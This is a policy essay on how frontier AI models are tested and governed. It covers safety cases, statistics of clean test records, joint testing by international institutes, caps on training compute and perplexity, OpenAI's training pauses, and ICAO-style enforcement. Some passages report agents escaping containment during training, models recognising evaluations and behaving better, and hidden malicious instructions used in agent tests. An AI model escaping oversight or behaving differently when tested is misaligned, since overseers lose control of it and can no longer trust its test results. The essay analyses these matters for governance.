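Testers need to measure separately what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. To measure its hacking ability, they turn the safeguards off, supply good tools and ask it to break into a practice system. To measure its tendencies, they give it ordinary work, perhaps including an impossible task, and watch whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. To test the safeguards, experts pose as criminals and try to get the finished product to help them.

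A model that is very good at hacking may still be safe to release if it rarely misbehaves and its safeguards hold. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

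### The safety case

Test scores alone can't tell officials whether a model is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "staff can use this agent without it damaging our systems or anyone else's", and supports it with smaller claims:

- The agent rarely attempts anything harmful. The evidence is tests of its tendencies.
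- Its permissions rule out the worst actions. The evidence is a review of what it can reach.
- Monitors would catch the rest in time. The evidence is drills with planted misbehaviour.

A reviewer then looks for the weakest claim. For example, if the monitors need two hours to notice something that an agent can finish in ten minutes, the argument fails even if the test scores are good.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations in 1992, after an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. But a safety case can become a paper exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

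OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

In November, OpenAI made the idea a more definite part of its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet depend on the model to behave well. Before staff use a model outside containment, OpenAI tests how it behaves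 and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Release requires further tests, including outside tests for the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

The weakness of a safety case is that the same company writes it, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, but senior management can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. A common standard should require developers to give each safety case to an outsider whose job is to find flaws in it.

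### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without breaking its limits. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks.

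There is a handy shortcut, the rule of three: divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Tests can easily miss rare failures. An agent that breaks its limits once in 5,000 tasks has a 55% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without doing so, yet it would break them about 200 times in a million tasks. Whether that is tolerable depends on the failure, since a company might accept 200 badly worded emails but not 200 break-ins.

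Developers can also pass by luck if they try often enough. If a developer tests five versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 23% chance that at least one completes 3,000 tasks without a failure. The rule should therefore require developers to report every attempt, and to use new tasks after a failure.

The calculation assumes that each trial is independent, which is often untrue. Running 300 tasks ten times each produces 3,000 results. But if the agent handles a given task the same way every time, they are only as informative as 300 results, and the upper limit rises to 1%. The effective number is usually somewhere in between. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two models had ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. Each model had mixed results on roughly half the puzzles, so repeating them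 provided information. After about five attempts, though, further repeats did little to reduce the uncertainty, and the testers would have learned more from new puzzles.

An unrepresentative test is worse, because repeating it won't reveal failures on the kinds of tasks it leaves out. If 4% of an agent's real tasks are in a language the test left out, and the agent fails 5% of them, those failures alone amount to 2,000 per million tasks, twice the maximum that the clean record seemed to imply.

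### What happened when institutes tested the same models

The best evidence on how far results differ between laboratories comes from the international network of government AI institutes. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, 2026) and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

In the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They met every week and followed the same broad methods, but the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records clear differences on two simple tests.

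| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, percentage correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores was largely technical. The institutes shared their code and records, and found differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Fixing these differences brought Singapore's score into line with the others.

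The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately made different choices. The American institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. If the pass mark had been 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries, even though no institute had made a mistake.

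The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest so far and the first to concentrate on agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, a malicious instruction was hidden in a file that the agent had to read. Others were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

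The agents did badly, with a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. The highest rates in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks were about 99%, although the models and topics were different.

Seah and colleagues counted an agent as failing a task when it did harm, when it refused an innocent request and, in some cases, when it couldn't work its tools. The agents passed 40% of tasks by this standard, but a country that counted only harmful actions as failures would get a much higher pass rate from the same records.

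The results also depended on whether people or AI models judged what the agents had done. One of the two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23% of cases, and the other in about 28%. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, so a country that relied on them would tend to pass agents that human judges would fail.

In the other part of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open models. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A fault like this is easy to overlook because it makes a model look less able, and therefore safer, than it is.

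Even the published accounts of the exercise conflict. Seah and colleagues found that making the output more random lowered the scores of "Model E" and barely affected "Model F". UK AISI's online summary reverses the two models. The summary is probably wrong, since the full report gives the scores at each setting, but another laboratory that read only the summary could choose poor settings for its own tests.

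### Accepting another country's results

Most countries will have to rely on tests done elsewhere, as other aviation regulators long relied on the FAA. The World Internet Conference group found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in technical safety and evaluation.

The joint exercises suggest that a country should be satisfied with another country's evidence before accepting its verdict on a model. It would need the exact model version, the settings, the definition of a pass, the results of every attempt and the full transcripts, and it should be able to repeat a sample of the tests. The three institutes needed the code and the records to explain their maths scores. A foreign regulator with only a certificate wouldn't know that those scores needed explaining.

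Every few months, laboratories could also all test the same model and publish their results, much as medical laboratories analyse identical samples to check their accuracy. If one laboratory's scores were regularly five points below the rest, other countries could adjust for the difference or stop accepting its results.

For dangerous abilities, countries should use the highest credible score instead of the average, because a criminal with months to work may well get more out of a model than a government tester with a week. For safeguards, they should use the result of the most successful attack.

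The network has been moving towards common methods. NIST (2026) reports that a meeting in December 2025 produced a preliminary consensus on automated testing, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July. Neither appears to oblige any member to accept another's results. China isn't a member, but EconoTimes reported that China and the United States expect to compare how they review advanced models before deployment.

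### Tests that models recognise, and tests that escape

A test of how a model tends to behave is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will appear safer than it is.

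Testers can make the tasks more realistic, as UK AISI recommended after the third exercise, or replay real work, as OpenAI does. They can also keep the tasks secret, but then other countries can't check whether the tasks are any good. One compromise is to publish tasks once new ones have replaced them.

A model's written reasoning can help reveal whether the model has recognised a test, and sometimes shows a harmful plan that the model didn't carry out. This safeguard is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

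Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the Hugging Face breach began during a test. Any serious test of a dangerous ability involves some of this risk, and the risk increases as testers try harder to bring out the ability.

The risk of a breakout during testing is a strong argument for countries to accept each other's results. If each test had a 1% chance of a breakout and ten countries each ran their own, the chance of at least one breakout would be almost 10%. For the most dangerous abilities, it would be better to run one test in a very secure facility, with observers from the other countries. The observers would have to trust the host more than some governments will want to.

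### Who should do the testing

The best case for letting companies test their own models is that they know them best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them. Staff can test a model every day during training, while an outsider may need weeks just to learn how the system works. Companies sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra as Critical. But they have an interest in their models passing, and OpenAI's staff missed several warnings in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

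Mandatory outside testing would deal with that conflict of interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic had already promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

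The value of outside testing depends on how much access testers have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders and governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from a rule requiring such access, but METR's experience with incomplete transcripts at OpenAI supports the warning.

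Critics distrust the proposal because it comes from Anthropic. Axios predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it choose the testers or set the pass marks, but a much weaker objection to outside testing, which would apply to Anthropic too.

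Government testers have no product to sell, and the law can give them power to demand access to models and block their release. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons that states should not share widely. OpenAI supports strengthening public institutions so that they can test models before deployment. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and ministers may press testers to pass a model from a favoured domestic company. UK AISI, a government tester, considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

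A workable rule would use developers, an outside laboratory and governments. Developers would run the full set of tests throughout training. The outside laboratory would repeat a sample of these and add secret tasks. A public body would choose the laboratory, and a levy on developers would pay for it, so that no developer could hire a lenient one. Governments would run the weapons tests and set the pass marks. If results conflicted, the more worrying one would stand until the testers had found the reason for the difference, as the three institutes did with their maths scores.

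## Setting limits on high-risk training

Safety tests measure a model that already exists, but a model can cause an incident while its developer is still training it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet during a training run. Governments could instead limit the training itself, though none appears to do so yet. The thresholds in current laws determine which developers have extra duties, and a developer that accepts those duties can train a model of any size.

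### Four kinds of limit

The debate about slowing AI down tends to mix up four kinds of limit, which need very different evidence.

| Limit | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No run above 10^26 operations | Records of how many chips ran, for how long and on what |
| Cap on measured capability | No model above an agreed score | The developer's best version of the model, and a test it has not trained on |
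| Conditions to meet before training goes on | No further training until an outsider accepts the safety case | The safety case, the evidence behind it and the authority to say no |
| Temporary stop after an incident | No training in the affected environment until a repair works | Records that each job stopped, and a test of the repair |

A compute cap is the easiest to apply in advance, because a developer has to plan the run and book the chips before it starts. A capability cap is harder, because nobody knows a model's score until the developer has done at least some of the training. The developer may therefore learn only afterwards that the model has exceeded the cap. Testing at intervals during training would help, as would setting the cap somewhat below the level that worries people.

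Conditions on training depend most on judgement. The early guidelines OpenAI published for its own safety documentation cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of past incidents. Two honest reviewers could read the same file on these subjects and disagree about whether training should continue. A temporary stop is easy to check on the first day, since the machines are either running the job or not, but deciding when to lift the stop takes the same kind of judgement.

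### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate a run's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

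For a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but 10% below the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. The developer could add 11% more training text without crossing the state threshold.

An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 2.6 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 90 days. If the data centre's records show that the run used 60,000 chips over the same period, the developer needs to explain the difference.

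The formula above counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many models is only some of them. It leaves out the operations added by reinforcement learning, though California's law includes them in the total. Developers can also legally get a strong model from a small run. Ansari lists four ways from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and letting the finished model work longer on each answer. In an example from the same paper, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference after training.

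### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a cap of 10^26 operations.

| Years after setting the cap | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from year 0 | What a 10^26 run would have taken in year 0 |
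|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

At this rate, in about 15 months developers could match a current model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^25. If the gain were only threefold a year, it would take 25 months, which is still less time than most treaties take to conclude.

Regulators could lower the cap by about 14% a month to keep up, but it would soon apply to many more people. At $2 an hour for each of the chips above, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million. A cap that fell sixfold a year would reach 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, and a run of that size costs about $640,000 at the same price. Universities and small companies can afford that. If such a run could produce a dangerous model, the rule should cover these developers too, but inspecting thousands of them would be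 far harder than inspecting a handful of companies.

The American threshold already looks too high. In a post on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that many took far fewer. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

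This affects incident reporting as well as caps. California requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if one of these Claude models injured someone after Anthropic lost control of it, the company might not have to tell the state. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, according to 机器之心.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it on experiments and on generating training data. Thousands of experiments can precede a single efficient training run, and a per-run cap would not count them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore prefers to cap the total compute a company uses for AI research, as *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) explains. This cap would be harder to evade, but inspectors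 would have to separate research from ordinary customer use, which can run on the same chips.

Ansari concludes that training compute is useful for a first screening of which models deserve attention but too weak to be the only criterion, which seems right for a cap on single training runs.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI proposes measuring the model instead. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and later train it with reinforcement learning. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

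Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about text it hasn't seen. If the model typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. A better model that typically gives that token a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both numbers fall as the model improves.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is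 Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise with "confidence in safety measures".

Perplexity has advantages over compute. It captures gains in pretraining efficiency, which a compute cap misses. It is a single number, and it doesn't top out as ordinary benchmarks do when models get everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agents learned some of the habits behind the Hugging Face breach.

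Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 机器之心 gives the numbers.

The most serious problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models by pretraining loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

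| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5, even though all three had a loss of 0.279.

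Loss would also be easy to game, because a developer could change its training method in ways that raise the loss without harming the final product. Making a model look weak on a broad set of benchmarks is harder, because the developer has to either make the product worse or lie about the results.

Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic ran an automated audit on four recent models that scored misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is thin evidence, because the audit covered only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may explain its better behaviour. Kaplan acknowledges that the result is preliminary.

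OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used for monitoring will improve as well. That may be true, but a training limit is meant for the case where monitoring falls behind.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially since a cap would give every laboratory a strong reason to focus on the other stages of training.

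The numbers from different laboratories aren't yet comparable either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that laboratories split text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which change the score. OpenAI's latest internal model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, but they measured it on different text, so the gap doesn't show which laboratory is ahead. A public body could fix much of this by keeping a secret collection of new writing and measuring every model's loss per character instead of per token. It would have to replace the text regularly, because a model that has already seen it will predict it too well.

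Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI proposed combining loss with other measurements, so OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's capability after all training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The hard part is agreeing on a number for any of these. Both companies have published curves, but neither has said publicly where on its curve the first limit should be.

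### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training for safety reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra | An agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September |
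| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use inside the company for the newest models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers |
| Length | Two weeks for the models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Until 1 October |
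| Conditions for resuming | Work on Astra or anything stronger had to move to the strictest safeguards | New barriers in two separate layers of protection; the affected run would not restart |

The August announcement came near the end of the two-week period it described. OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it would stop any work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that some training had resumed by 18 August, but that the largest planned run "remains suspended". Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the delay would affect later ones.

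Better monitoring also required more compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitors, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, use about 20% as much compute as the work they check.

The September incident was less severe than the July breach, and OpenAI caught it much faster. Its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached a human reviewer three minutes later. In July, staff had taken hours to begin stopping the tests. The September incident is still worrying because the agent's training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

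By November the company had gone further and cut frontier training's live connection to the internet. A job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important training for two weeks without disrupting its products. They are weaker evidence that voluntary pauses are enough, because OpenAI chose the scope and conditions and decided when it had met them. After the August announcement, some commenters asked how outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. Others suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. No particular evidence supports either suspicion, but nobody outside the company could rule them out.

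Altman said publicly that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A company that acts alone has to keep judging how long its finances and competitive position will allow it to continue. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had just widened to $12.3 billion, and its investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

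### What a required stop would add

A required stop would bind companies that don't want to pause. It would also give someone outside the company the job of asking whether a repair has worked. Nobody outside OpenAI had that job when it restarted its hacking tests in July.

A government could also require other developers with the same weakness to stop, much as regulators grounded every airline's 737 MAX. The company that had the incident would then lose less by stopping, since its rivals couldn't use the time to get ahead.

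It is less clear who could give the order. No American regulator has a clear power to halt a training run. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but that does little to stop a model from being trained in California. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees, but still expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature. The government of the country where the training happens is the only realistic choice, because it has the police and the courts. An international agreement could let the country that suffered the harm ask that government to halt the training and require a written answer within a day.

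The order should say from the beginning what will end it. One workable version has two stages:

- A senior official can stop work in the affected environment for 72 hours if an agent has got out of it. The official needs a credible report but not a known cause.
- An independent panel can extend the stop to 30 days with published reasons, and renew it. It ends earlier if outside testers try to get out of the repaired environment and fail.

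Other developers would have 14 days to show that they don't have the same fault. Any developer that couldn't would have to stop the same kind of work until it had fixed the fault.

The direct cost would be modest. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can usually resume from the last one. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example sat idle for two weeks at $2 an hour each, the bill would be about $19 million, or 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Falling two weeks behind a competitor in another country would do a developer more harm.

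Like any penalty, an order to stop training would give developers a reason to hide incidents. To reward reporting, the order could cover only the affected environment if the developer reports within a day of detecting an incident, but all its frontier training if it waits and an outsider finds out. A minister could also misuse the power against a developer that had annoyed the government, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

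### How much to slow down

The strictest proposals are treaties with binding caps on training. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and enforce this by tracking AI chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Without that ban, more efficient training methods would weaken this cap, as they would any other. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, a 10^24 run would match a current 10^26 run in about two and a half years. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't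 yet exist.

Lifland cites the draft as one possible deal and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants AI development to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up so much that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. The November sequel proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people understanding or directing the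 work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

Modelling suggests that these measures would delay AI progress less than their supporters might hope. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement gains two or three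 days.

Some critics find this hopeless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. That criticism is fair for the 14 days, but less so for a legal waiting period that an agency could extend. A short wait would also give outside evaluators their first guaranteed look at a new model before developers use it to help build the next one.

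In an open letter of 28 July called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter leaves open when to use these tools, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could still sign it.

One of opponents' two main arguments is that leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The argument has some merit. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would cover more of its own models, but also any newcomer that can spend about $14 million on a single run. A capability limit set just above the current frontier would give the leaders time to profit from their position while costing them little. These are good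 reasons not to let the companies choose the threshold or the capability limit, but they don't show that the danger is invented. OpenAI's largest planned run was also among the first things to stop.

The other argument is that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone. Amodei shares this fear, which is partly why he opposes a pause. The strength of the argument depends on the length of the delay. If the American lead were six months, a measure that delayed American developers by two months would still leave them four months ahead. A slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks necessary to make the risk very small, would use up any plausible lead and so couldn't work unless China joined it.

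The two governments have so far agreed to discuss incidents and how they assess advanced models, but they are still far from limiting what either may train. To avoid failing as the Baruch Plan did, a limit on both sides would have to allow the side that is behind to catch up to the limit, and each side would need a way to detect a secret training run by the other.

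## Checking compliance and enforcing the standard

Enforcing a standard requires someone to detect violations and someone with the power to penalize them. In aviation, different bodies do these jobs. ICAO audits governments but can't punish them, while the United States and the European Union restrict flights from countries whose oversight they consider too weak.

### How ICAO audits governments

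ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation regulator, not its airlines. They ask up to 790 standard questions, such as whether the country has enough qualified inspectors and whether it makes airlines fix known faults. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory result. By the end of 2024, the auditors had covered 187 of ICAO's 193 members, and the average score had risen from 62.5% to 68.7% in ten years, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. ICAO reported an average of 69% for 2025.

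Countries average 78% on having aviation laws but only 57% on resolving known safety problems. They score lowest on accident investigation, at 56%, because many lack the staff, money or legal procedures to do what Annex 13 requires. Governments that sign an AI agreement should expect the same pattern, because a legislature can pass a law in months but it takes years to train people who can inspect a developer or run an inquiry.

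Audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) reports 15 audits in 2025, plus six missions to check whether countries had fixed earlier faults. At that rate, auditing every member once would take almost 13 years. The backlog of open findings is growing, since auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

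ICAO's strongest measure is to publish a "significant safety concern", which it does when a country lets an airline or other operator that falls short of the minimum requirements keep its authorisation, creating an immediate safety risk. Every member state receives the detailed findings and can decide how to respond. ICAO cannot close airspace or impose any other sanction, as UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains.

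### Losing access to a market

The FAA puts each country in one of two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, with extra surveillance, but can't add any. Those that don't already fly there can't start unless they lease aircraft and crews from an approved airline.

Mexico spent more than two years in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers. Thailand regained the top rating almost a decade later, in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

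The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. The airline can first see the evidence and argue its case in writing and in person, according to the regulation reproduced in Europalov's *Luftfartsselskaper underlagt driftsforbud i EU/EØS-området ('sikkerhetslisten') pr. 8.6.2026* (2026). After the June 2026 update, the EU banned 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. A listing can also deter passengers from flying with the airline elsewhere. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would book with a listed airline.

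Kyrgyzstan is a good example of a country that changed its practice. The EU banned all its airlines in October 2006, after experts found that its regulator couldn't enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main business elsewhere. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) reports that Kyrgyzstan later revised its aviation law and, between December 2025 and February 2026, reassessed every airline it had certified. Only eight of 21 kept their certificates. An EU team visited in March, and the ban ended in June, although the EU still found weaknesses in training and record-keeping.

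The European Commission argues that countries under scrutiny tend to improve, but it runs the list and has an interest in saying so. The Kyrgyz case supports the argument, but the ban lasted almost 20 years, and the final push came while a state-owned company was buying aircraft to fly to Germany. A market ban therefore seems to work best when the government badly wants access to the market.

Audits alone have a more mixed record. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 countries had improved by an average of 21 points and 39 had got worse by an average of 15.

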